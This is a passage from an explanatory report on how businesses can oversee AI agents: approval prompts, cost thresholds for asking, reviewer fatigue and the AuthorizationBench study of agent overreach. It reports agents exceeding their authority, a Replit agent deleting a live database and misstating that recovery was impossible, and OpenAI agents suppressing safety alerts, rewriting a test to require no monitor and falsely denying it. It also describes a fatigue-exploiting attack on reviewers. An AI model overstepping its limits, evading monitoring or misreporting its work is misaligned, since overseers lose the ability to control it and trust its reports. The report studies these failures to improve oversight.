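People shown even the most basic prompt in this experiment refused 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found a higher rate. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 people who approved each action separately blocked 59.6% of the overreaching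 actions and allowed 94.1% of those the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each action.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's because the tasks differed in ways that should matter. Yan's session had only 18 prompts, which described everyday actions in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved. Bad requests were common in both smaller studies (seven in 18 for Yan, half for Hossain and colleagues), so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones, which is much closer to a real approval gate. None of the three experiments varied how rare the bad requests were, so we can only guess how much rarity matters.

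Yan's results for single actions also show that people object to some kinds of overreach more than others. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked for a call, 12 let it add $12 of travel insurance, and only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some of the overreach that people "failed" to block was probably help they were glad to have.

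The shop can easily follow this advice. The prompt should show that the agent is asking to pay $900 on an order whose warranty has expired, to a customer who has already had two refunds this month, instead of showing a tool name and a string of values. But a more detailed prompt takes longer to read. At the median times in the table, 1,000 decisions would take about four and a half hours with the short description and over nine with the consequences included.

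### Which decisions suit human approval

Wang, Li and Tian argue that agents will always need human approval for some things, because only the user knows what they meant, and a better model can't supply what a request leaves out. They add that, as of April, none of the 21 production systems they examined relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Anthropic's change of default in August has weakened this part of the case. The argument about missing information holds up better because it doesn't depend on what companies ship.

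It applies most clearly to people who supervise their own agents. The shop's employee is not the principal, and may know no more than the agent about whether the owner would make an exception for a customer of ten years. If the agent is unsure, it should ask the owner. As with advice, the employee's approval adds most when the employee knows a fact that the agent doesn't.

Approval also works better for a few large decisions than for many small ones. If a batch of kettles is faulty, the manager can consider and approve one plan to refund everyone who bought one, up to the purchase price, instead of reviewing several hundred routine refunds. The harness can then check each payment against that plan.

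When actions can wait, the shop can review them together at the end. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them together. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it unprompted. In the other three, the changes were still on hold for the user to reject. Refunds suit this arrangement because the agent can queue them all day and an employee can check the list before the money goes out. Three refunds on one order are much easier to spot in a list than in three separate prompts. Reviewing at the end doesn't work for actions that take effect immediately and can't be undone, such as emailing a customer. The shop has to either approve each email before the harness sends it or let it go out without approval.

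That leaves actions that are rare, expensive and hard to reverse, such as a $2,000 refund to a bank account that the shop has never paid before. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is probably right, even though people in one experiment missed 86% of dangerous commands. Someone who gets two such requests a day, knows that they are risky and has time to phone the customer can judge them much better than a tester on the fifty-first prompt. A $12 refund for a chipped mug doesn't need this review, and every prompt about one makes the employee a little less likely to read the next. The right cutoff between $12 and $2,000 depends on how much errors and interruptions harm the shop.

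## Calculating when an agent should act and when it should ask

A shop can compare expected losses to estimate the cutoff between refunds its agent pays alone and refunds it asks about. An expected loss is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability, so a 2% chance of losing $500 counts as $10.

### Acting, asking or refusing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this kind of reasoning to software assistants. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step. Its test system, LookOut, read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

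Horvitz gave each choice one value for a user who wants the service and another for a user who doesn't. If p is the probability that the user wants it, then

*expected value of acting = p × value of acting when wanted + (1 − p) × value of acting when unwanted.*

The expected values of asking and of doing nothing have the same form, and LookOut chose the option with the highest value. Acting is best when p is high, and doing nothing is best when p is low. Asking is usually best in between, because it is only a little worse than acting for a user who wants the service and much better for one who doesn't. This gives one threshold between doing nothing and asking, and another between asking and acting. Both vary with the circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut needs a higher probability before opening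 one.

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, extends this to robots that take instructions through a language model and can refuse them. Whoever runs the robot sets a loss for each combination of action and instruction. These are some of Derner's values:

| | Clear instruction | Unsafe instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 0 |

Suppose an instruction is either clear, with probability p, or unsafe. The expected loss is 20(1 − p) for executing, p + 2(1 − p) for asking and 4p for refusing. Executing has the lowest expected loss when p is above 18/19 (about 95%), refusing when p is below 40%, and asking in between. The full version also covers ambiguous and impossible instructions.

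Derner tested the method on written household instructions with three small models. The method's average loss per instruction was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for an unguarded agent and for models that were only given a prompt, including a prompt that stated the losses. In settings the method had not been fitted to, its loss was significantly lower in about half the comparisons and never significantly higher. It executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions.

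### The money threshold

For refunds, the shop can turn the comparison into a sum of money. Let e be the chance that the agent's proposed payment is wrong, L the loss if it is, c the cost of asking a reviewer, and d the chance that the reviewer catches the error. Assume for now that reviewers never refuse a correct payment. Then

*expected loss from acting = e × L*

*expected loss from asking = c + e × (1 − d) × L.*

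Asking is cheaper when e × d × L is greater than c, which means that the agent should ask about any payment where

*L > c / (d × e).*

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the rule for the case where the reviewer catches every error (d = 1). The agent should then ask whenever its probability of being right is below 1 − c/L.

Suppose each question costs the shop $2, which is about five minutes of work at $24 an hour. The agent is wrong 2% of the time, and a wrong payment costs the shop the whole refund. With a perfect reviewer, the agent should ask before paying any refund above $100. That threshold rises to about $111 if the reviewer catches 90% of errors, and to about $735 if the reviewer catches only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that people refused in Anthropic's experiment.

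The threshold rises to $735 only because the review is worse, so it doesn't show that the agent can pay $700 refunds alone any more safely than before. An unreviewed $700 refund has an expected loss of $14 however good or bad the available reviewer is. Asking the poor reviewer leaves the total at about $14.10, including the $2 cost of the review, so it isn't worth doing. Asking a reviewer who catches 90% of errors lowers the total to $3.40.

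The shop would do better to improve the check. Even at $5, a check that catches 90% of errors pays for itself on refunds above $278, and it reduces the expected loss on a $700 refund to $6.40.

These figures are less precise than they look. If the shop audits 500 refunds and finds 10 wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 3.6%, which puts the threshold with the better reviewer between $62 and $222. The error rate will also differ between kinds of refund. It might be 0.5% for refunds on a familiar kettle, which gives a threshold of $444, and 5% for refunds on a new product, which gives $44.

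### Reviewers who refuse good payments

Real reviewers also refuse correct payments. If they refuse a share f of them, and each such refusal costs W, asking is cheaper only when

*e × d × L > c + (1 − e) × f × W.*

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people shown the prompt arranged around consequences refused 75.8% of unsafe requests, but also 14.2% of legitimate ones. If the shop's reviewer did the same, and each wrongful refusal cost $10 in extra emails and lost goodwill, the threshold would rise from $132 to $224. That is still better than the $313 threshold for the short description, with which people refused 45% of unsafe requests and 8.3% of legitimate ones.

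A flat $10 is probably too low for W, the cost of a wrongful refusal, because wrongly refusing a $900 refund does more harm than wrongly refusing a $12 one. Of 100 refunds, 98 are correct, and a reviewer with the clearer prompt's error rates would refuse about 14 of them to stop 1.5 bad ones. Once a wrongful refusal costs more than about 11% of the refund, asking this reviewer costs more than it saves, whatever the size of the refund. Reviewers who see fewer bad requests than these participants did might refuse far fewer good ones. The shop can also reduce W by having a doubtful reviewer contact the customer instead of refusing.

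### Losses the shop can't undo

L depends on how much of a wrong refund the shop can get back. If it holds payments overnight and can cancel 80% of the wrong ones at almost no cost, the average loss falls to a fifth of the refund. The threshold with the better reviewer then rises from $111 to $556 because refunds are safer, which was not the reason for the rise to $735.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes, from R0, for actions that only read information, to R4, which includes disclosing information to outsiders. They set three conditions for restoring things exactly:

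- The system has a full record of the earlier state.
- Whoever is responsible for the action can restore that state without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A refund that has reached the customer fails the last condition, so getting the money back is at best compensation. Deleting an email doesn't undo a disclosure either. Waghmare and Sufi add that an action can do serious harm before it is remedied, so a shop should use reversibility to adjust L but still consider how bad the error would be.

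Judging reversibility requires care. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of their draft ratings with an AI's help, the new rating matched the draft in 75 cases and was higher in 67. Undoing an action can also cause new damage. In the researchers' experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased changes that someone else had made since.

Remedies also cost money, so *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) counts an action as reversible only if undoing it fits within a set budget. A shopping agent could add an item to a cart without asking, but would ask before placing an order that was expensive to return. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that once an agent has taken an action that needs compensation, nothing it does later can avoid that cost. A designer can reduce the cost only by changing the tools or postponing the irreversible step, as the overnight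 hold does.

Sometimes waiting is better than either acting or asking. *Metis AI* (2026) draws on work by the economists Dixit and Pindyck, who treated an irreversible commitment like a financial option because acting now gives up the chance to learn more first. If the returned coffee machine arrives tomorrow, the agent may do best to wait a day.

*Metis AI* also argues that minimizing expected loss is the wrong approach when a loss is unbounded and unrecoverable. This objection matters little for a refund of at most $2,000, but more for leaking the customer database, where any figure for L would be a guess that almost entirely determined the answer.

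Expected loss also leaves out risk aversion. The calculation treats one loss of $2,000 as no worse than twenty losses of $100. That is reasonable if the shop makes many refunds and the errors are unrelated, because the losses average out. A shop short of cash might instead multiply each loss L by 1 + L/1,000, so that losing $1,000 counts as losing $2,000. The $111 threshold then falls to $101, and the $735 threshold to $493.

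Errors with a common cause are a bigger worry. A fault that makes all 1,000 refunds wrong on one day in fifty causes the same average number of errors as 20 unrelated mistakes a day. The threshold for a single refund is the same in both cases, but 1,000 wrong refunds in one day could ruin the shop.

### When the agent's confidence is wrong

The agent could estimate e, the chance of error, separately for each refund, which would be better than using an average if the estimates were good. But if it puts e at 1% when it is really 5%, it will apply a threshold of $222 instead of $44 and pay every refund between those amounts without asking.

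Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate whether solutions to 100 difficult coding tasks would work. Those using Gemini 3 Pro predicted success 77% of the time, on average, but succeeded 22% of the time. Telling agents to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. Newer models have replaced those in this study, so the gap may have changed.

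A developer can correct an agent's general overconfidence by comparing its past estimates with results and adjusting new estimates to match. For one model, this almost eliminated the average gap between estimates and results, but the adjustment can't show which tasks will fail. Given one successful and one failed solution, agents doing ordinary reviews rated the successful one higher only 51% to 58% of the time, barely better than chance.

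People need to review much less of an agent's work when the agent can identify its own likely errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability.

Confidence estimates also need to be precise enough to distinguish between instructions. One common method is to ask a model the same question ten times and count the votes. The votes are often unanimous, so very different instructions get the same estimate. For example, if unanimous votes were right 93% of the time, a robot that needed 95% confidence to act would not execute an instruction even when the vote was unanimous. In Derner's tests, two of six model setups that relied on votes alone never executed a clear instruction. Combining the votes with graded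 scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk solved the problem.

Telling the model how serious errors would be isn't enough. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate their predictions were likely to be, then let them act or ask. The estimated accuracy at which a model would ask half the time ranged from 53% to over 100%, so some models would usually ask even when almost certain to be right.

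They then told a small Qwen model that an error was four times as bad as a question. Its share of correct choices between acting and asking rose only from 62.0% to 63.9%, or to 78.8% when the model also reasoned at length. After training to do the calculation, the model chose correctly 100% of the time when it was told how accurate it was, and about 84% of the time when it wasn't. It seems safer for the shop to measure e itself and have the harness apply the threshold.

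### When to check a long task

So far, this section has treated each action separately, but an agent working through many steps can build on an early mistake. If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 35% of the time. Checking every step is tedious, but checking only at the end may mean redoing nearly everything.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise agents. When the result looked wrong, people usually went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited for it to redo the rest. They then built a model that schedules checks to minimize the expected time this process takes.

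For each possible next check, the model sums the time to confirm the work and the expected time for what follows. If the work is correct, the agent continues to the next check. If it isn't, the user has to find the first wrong step, correct it and wait for the agent to redo everything after it. The model weights these outcomes using the success rates of the individual steps. It works backwards from the end of the task, choosing the best next check from each point.

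Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every task both with the scheduled checks and with a single check at the end. The scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. They reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

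Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so the savings would probably be smaller with a more reliable agent. People also compared the schedule only with a single check at the end. The test therefore doesn't show that calculating the timing works better than checking every few steps.

The model accounts only for time and assumes the agent can redo any mistake. That assumption fits adding items to a shopping cart better than making a payment. If the refund agent looks up an order, verifies the warranty, works out an amount, pays it and emails the customer, the most important check comes just before it pays, even if checking at another point would save more time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions require checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

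When errors spread, reviewing some actions can also be worthwhile even if the harm from a single unreviewed action is less than the cost of a review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple model in which the harm from each unreviewed action grows with the share of actions that nobody reviews. In an illustrative example where the harm per action starts at a third of the cost of a review, the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions, whereas without any spread it would be to review none.

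### When questions use up attention

The money threshold treats d as fixed, but a reviewer with more to review may catch a smaller share of mistakes. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If d is 5%, the threshold in the refund example is $2,000, so it wouldn't be worth asking that reviewer about any refund the shop makes.

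*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accounts for a reviewer's fatigue when deciding whether to pass a case to a person. The simulated reviewers improve during a short warm-up and then get worse with each case. On image-classification tasks, the system was more accurate than methods that assume a reviewer's performance never changes, when compared at the same share of cases left to the AI.

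*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applies the idea to approval gates, using 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Fixed rules and a language model score each action's risk, and any action that scores above a cutoff goes to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a set capacity. After that, each review lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reaches that minimum at the 65th review.

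| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions to review for the best result | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending too few actions to the reviewer lets dangerous ones run unreviewed, while sending too many tires the reviewer before the dangerous ones arrive. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with a reviewer capacity of 25, an attacker who added 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time against a policy that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer. When the policy sent only 26%, the attacker always failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

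Turan says these results follow from the assumed fatigue curve and are not measurements of real people. Also, about two-thirds of the 125 simulated actions were dangerous, a far higher share than a reviewer would normally see. The simulation supports the idea that reviewing everything can be worse than reviewing less, but the 64% and 72% figures are not targets for a real shop.

Sending more refunds to a reviewer can lose the shop money even when each added review looks worthwhile. Suppose the reviewer checks 100 refunds a day, averaging $600, and catches 90% of the errors. The shop then lowers its limit, which adds 150 refunds a day averaging $180, and the reviewer now catches only 60% of all errors. Each added review costs $2 and prevents an average loss of $2.16, so together they save $24 a day after their own cost. But the reviewer also misses more errors among the original 100 refunds,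 which costs the shop $360 a day. The cost of asking about a refund should therefore include losses from the errors the reviewer misses in other refunds because of the extra work.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study a related problem in which several agents put questions to the same person. Each agent lacks some information, which it can look for in the records or request from the person. They prove that no method that scores each question separately can always pick the best one for the person to answer next.

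In one example, an agent has an urgent question whose answer is probably in the records, and a second agent has a less urgent question whose answer probably isn't. With only these two, the person should answer the urgent question first. If a third agent has a question that only the person can answer, the person should start with the second agent's question, because the first agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for the third.

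Wang and colleagues' method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. On 864 simulated sets of tasks, it reduced the total penalty by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. They also found that an agent with other work to do should often ask sooner, since it can keep working while it waits. Their simulated person always answers correctly, even when tired, so the reduction comes from shorter delays and fewer unnecessary searches and questions.

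Errors can become harder for a reviewer to catch as an agent improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If the refund agent's error rate halves to 1% and the reviewer still catches 90% of errors, the threshold doubles from $111 to $222. If the reviewer now catches only 50%, the threshold rises to $400. Of that increase, $111 comes from the agent's lower error rate and $178 from the reviewer's lower catch rate.

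### What a threshold leaves out

Using a threshold requires people to agree on what counts as an error. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers. It labeled 87 actions safe as the pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as the cautious one. Refunds have similar borderline cases, such as a loyal customer whose warranty expired last week. The shop's owner has to decide whether refunding that customer is a mistake before anyone can measure e.

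The shop also has to decide whose losses count. If L and W include only the shop's money, wrongly refusing a customer who will never complain costs nothing, so the calculation would favour refusing people who don't argue.

If customers learn that the agent pays any claim under $111, dishonest ones will claim $110, and the error rate just below the limit will rise. Splitting a large claim into small ones has much the same effect. Reviewing a random sample of small refunds lets the shop notice the change and discourages people from trying.

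Like an approval prompt, a threshold applied to each action separately can miss a dangerous combination of actions. In Turan's example, an agent reads a password, writes it to a public file and then publishes the file.

When a shop can't put a price on an error, it can set a maximum error rate instead. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent ask for help as rarely as possible while limiting how often it acts alone when help would have improved the result. The shop still has to choose the limit, but many owners would find that easier than pricing a lost customer.

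Any finite loss also makes some chance of the worst outcome acceptable. With the losses in Derner's table, the robot would execute an instruction with a 5% chance of being unsafe. Raising the loss for an unsafe execution from 20 to 100 cuts the acceptable chance to about 1%. If the shop never wants its agent to send one customer's address to another customer, it should forbid the action instead of giving it a very large L.

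## Whether agents stay within limits given as instructions

The shop can forbid an action with a written instruction or in software. An instruction never to pay more than $100 without asking is a stated limit. It makes the model less likely to propose a larger payment without asking, but if the model does so anyway, the payment goes through. A harness that refuses any payment call above $100 imposes an enforced limit, which holds whatever the model writes.

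Some limits are hard to put into software. A program can check whether a sum exceeds $100, but it can't easily detect whether an email promises a refund. Other limits go unwritten because they seem obvious. An owner who asks the agent to summarise the week's complaints clearly doesn't want it to refund anyone, even without saying so.

### AuthorizationBench

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents overreach when no software stops them. Its benchmark, AuthorizationBench, came out in October 2026 and starts from 44 documented cases in which an agent did more than its user had authorized. For each case, the researchers wrote an authorization contract that states the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions that count as unauthorized. In one example, a user wants an agent to diagnose a coding error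 and consult a programming forum, but has not authorized it to post there. In a test run, the agent posted sensitive code on the forum and then reported the correct fix, so it both completed the task and overreached.

The researchers turned the 44 cases into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. Each task runs in a sandbox of simulated services, where the agent can take the unauthorized action but can also finish the task without it. A simulated user answers the agent's questions but never volunteers what the limit is. The task materials don't state the limit either, so the benchmark mostly tests whether agents work out an implied limit rather than obey an explicit one.

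Zhang and colleagues ran four models in three harnesses, each at low and high reasoning effort, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Another model judged whether each run completed the task and whether it overreached. A human checked 100 of the overreach verdicts and agreed with 97.

Agents overreached in 19.2% of runs. Across configurations, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

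| Model | Overreach at low effort | Overreach at high effort | Tasks completed | Runs in which the agent asked the user before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% | 95.7% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 95.1% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% | 83.1% | 8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% | 94.8% | 30% |

Whether agents completed a task was unrelated to whether they stayed within their authority. They exceeded it in 19.1% of the runs they completed and 19.7% of those they didn't, and the correlation between completion and overreach across the 24 configurations was zero. A shop that chooses an agent by how many requests it resolves learns little about whether the agent keeps to its limits.

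More reasoning made no difference overall (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high), but GPT-5.6 Sol improved and Claude Sonnet 5 got worse, and both changes were statistically significant. Perhaps extra reasoning gives a model more chances both to notice a limit and to find a justification for crossing it.

The stakes didn't matter much either. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, agents overreached in 17.9% of runs when doing so would cause direct harm, such as losing money or leaking private data, and in 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

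### Ordinary pressures and malicious instructions

Every task puts some pressure on the agent. In 118 tasks the pressure is malicious, with a document or message that either orders the unauthorized action directly or contains a forged policy or approval. In the other 168 it is ordinary, such as a vague instruction, an expired instruction that still looks current, or a proper route that takes more steps than a shortcut. The refund agent would face malicious pressure if a customer's message contained a hidden command to pay $2,000, and ordinary pressure if a friendly customer said that shops always cover return postage.

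In 87 matched pairs, agents overreached in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious pressure. Overreach was more common under ordinary pressure for all four models and all three harnesses. A likely reason is that developers have trained models to distrust commands planted in documents, whereas a reasonable-sounding request looks like part of the job.

The benchmark's malicious texts were fixed in advance, but a real attacker can try many versions and aim for the most damaging action, so the results don't establish that attackers are the smaller danger. Every task also involved some pressure, so the comparison can't show how much either kind of pressure added to what agents would have done anyway.

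### Agents that asked first

In 31.8% of runs, agents asked the simulated user a question before finishing. They overreached in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the rest. After adjustment for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, the odds of overreach were still 40% lower in runs with a question (95% confidence interval 25% to 52%).

This association is hard to interpret because of when the agents asked their questions. In 313 runs, the agent both overreached and asked a question, but in 214 of those, every question came after the first unauthorized action, so asking can't have prevented it. Counting those 214 as runs in which the agent didn't ask first widens the gap, with overreach in about 5% of runs in which the agent asked first and 25% of the others. That comparison is also unfair, for a different reason: an agent that oversteps in its first few moves has had no time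 to ask.

Some tasks may also present an obvious choice that both prompts the agent to ask and makes the right answer clear. Testing whether asking helps would require making agents ask in a random half of runs. The benefit would probably be smaller with real people, because the simulated user refused every unauthorized proposal that agents put to it, and people in the approval experiments did far worse.

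### Why 19.2% is not an everyday rate

Zhang and colleagues started from known failures and built every task around a boundary that an agent had already crossed or might plausibly cross. This design doesn't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. Most of the shop's 1,000 daily requests are for things like cracked kettles and don't tempt an agent to exceed its authority, so the study's rate doesn't imply 192 cases of overreach a day.

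Other features of the benchmark tend to make it understate how often agents exceed their limits. It counts only the unauthorized actions listed in each contract. Runs also stop after about five minutes or 35 turns, which leaves out problems that develop over a long session. It is unknown how far these omissions offset the effect of the deliberately difficult tasks.

The rate also depends on how strictly people read an instruction. In one task, a user asked an AI agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI added the venue, the ticket tier and a short memo. The judging model didn't count this as overreach. The human checker did, although many users would have been pleased with the additions.

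The benchmark is more useful for comparing agents and for identifying the tasks on which they overreach. The researchers ran 30 tasks three times in every configuration, and the agent overreached at least once in 24.3% of the combinations of task and configuration. If overreach occurred at random at the overall rate, that figure would be about 47%. Agents therefore seem to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, so a shop could find many of its own agent's weak points by testing each kind of request a few times.

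### Whether it helps to write the limit down

An explicit limit ought to work better than an implied one. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overeager Coding Agents*, using coding tasks with no attacker. In one task, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, but another is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four coding agents in the paper's illustration deleted the backup.

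Each of 76 such tasks had two versions of the prompt, which differed only in a paragraph stating what the user had consented to. Claude Code was given both versions with each of three models. The models overreached in 0.0%, 3.9% and 3.9% of runs with the paragraph, and in 17.1%, 21.1% and 15.8% without it.

A written limit probably helps, but the size of the effect is doubtful and varies a lot with the task. Qu and colleagues had picked the 76 tasks by hand. When they also varied the wording, the files and the distractions, the effect for one model shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

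The main part of the study covered 500 tasks and about 7,500 runs, and the average overreach rate was 10.8%. The true rate is probably a little lower, because a human checker who reviewed a sample of 50 runs rejected about a quarter of the cases the automatic rules flagged. The rejected cases were all of one type.

The harness mattered much more here than in AuthorizationBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues describe as asking before it continues. In AuthorizationBench, OpenHands did only slightly better than the other two harnesses (18.1%, against 19.6% and 19.7%). AuthorizationBench's sandbox deliberately left out controls that would block the unauthorized action, which may be why the harnesses had such similar rates. If so, the difference Qu and colleagues found comes from software that interrupts the agent,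 not from a model that respects limits better.

In *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up that adapts its scenarios to draw out this behavior, agents overreached on 19.51% of tasks. The similarity to AuthorizationBench's 19.2% is probably a coincidence, since each figure depends on how tempting the researchers made the tasks.

### Explicit limits that failed

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with a Replit coding agent. He had ordered a freeze on all changes. According to SaaStr's account, the instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent went on making changes and deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and nearly 1,200 company profiles. It then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data by hand.

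The agent's explanation was that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. Models generate such explanations after the fact, so they are poor evidence of the cause. The app used the same database for development and live data, and the agent had full access to it, so only the instructions protected the records. Replit responded by separating the development and live databases. According to Replit's documentation, its agent now reads live data through a read-only copy, which enforces a limit that was previously only an instruction.

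In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, lost hundreds of emails to OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her posts about what went wrong. The arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the record of the session outgrew what the model could take in. The harness then compacted the record, which means that it replaced older material with a shorter version, and her instruction disappeared. (She couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer.)

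This is Yue's own diagnosis. She had also tried to remove every instruction that told the agent to be proactive, and said she might have missed one. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "reportedly" tried to delete her emails. If Yue is right, wording the instruction more clearly or forcefully would not have helped, because the model no longer had it. The agent later saved a "hard rule" to its memory about getting approval first, which is another limit given as an instruction.

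The refund agent could fail the same way if the shop tested it on twenty requests and then ran it all day in a single session. The shop can prevent this fairly easily by starting a new session, with the full instructions, for each request.

*OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) covers two cases that OpenAI described in October 2026 from its own engineering work. In both, agents weakened the systems that monitor AI behavior, even though they still had their instructions. In the first case, a researcher asked an agent to collect employee feedback from Slack, a messaging service, without posting anything there. When a safety monitor stalled, the agent at first concluded that the ban on messages didn't cover automatic safety alerts. It then decided that it did, and had a second agent suppress the alerts. The monitor kept recording but no longer alerted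 anyone.

In the second case, an agent was copying part of a program from a reference version. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When it passed the work to a subagent, it weakened that instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference, and both it and the subagent took this as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required its absence. When the user asked the agent whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

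In the Slack case, the agent broke one limit by applying another too broadly. It took "post nothing" to include safety alerts, which the researcher presumably did not intend. Similarly, if a shop tells its agent not to bother the manager with small problems, the agent might stop reporting suspected fraud.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI suggested the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. The company plans to test whether the models fail to understand why monitoring matters or have a specific tendency to evade it. Explaining the rule better might fix a lack of understanding, but probably not a tendency to evade monitoring.

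*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that accompanies a risk report on February and March 2026, lists 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent overreached and acted deceptively. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. OpenAI's two cases give less reason to be confident in monitoring.

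These incidents show that a clear, emphatic limit can fail, though not how often explicit limits do. They also show that asking the agent what happened is a bad way to check. Replit's agent was wrong about whether the data was recoverable, and OpenAI's gave a false answer to a direct question. The shop should check the payment service's records rather than ask its agent.

### What training can change

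These failures may be fixable because they are failures of particular models, which developers can retrain. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that a model trained specifically to remember them stayed aligned for longer. The company also built tests from failures in real use, and says that improving its models' performance on these tests led to safer behavior after release. This is OpenAI's account of its own models, but it addresses the kind of failure that Yue described.

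On identical AuthorizationBench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol overreached in about 15% of runs and GLM 5.3 in about 24%, though they completed nearly the same share of tasks. The difference presumably comes from how their developers built them. Training worked better than instructions in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment, where a small model learned when to ask only after practising the calculation.

In OpenAI's October cases, both agents considered whether to keep the monitoring and then found reasons not to, so better memory would not have prevented these cases. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, addresses this problem more directly by ranking human control above finishing a task. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not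 yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence on whether models would follow it.

Such a rule would be most useful when an agent knows about a limit and can't finish its task within it. It would do less for the failures in AuthorizationBench, where agents could always finish without overreaching and often may not have recognised the limit. A model that gives up whenever a rule might apply will also leave a lot of work undone. This is a small problem for the refund agent, because if it can't pay a $150 claim within its limit, an employee spends a few minutes on the request.

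Training would have to improve a lot before the shop could rely on it alone. An agent that overreached on one request in a thousand would do so about once a day. The shop could accept that if it meant an extra $50 on a refund, but not if it meant sending one customer's address to another.

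## Limits enforced outside the model: allow-lists, caps and scoped credentials

A limit holds only if every action passes through the software that enforces it. For the refund agent, that software is the part of the harness that checks the model's proposals before they reach the payment service.

### One refund, step by step

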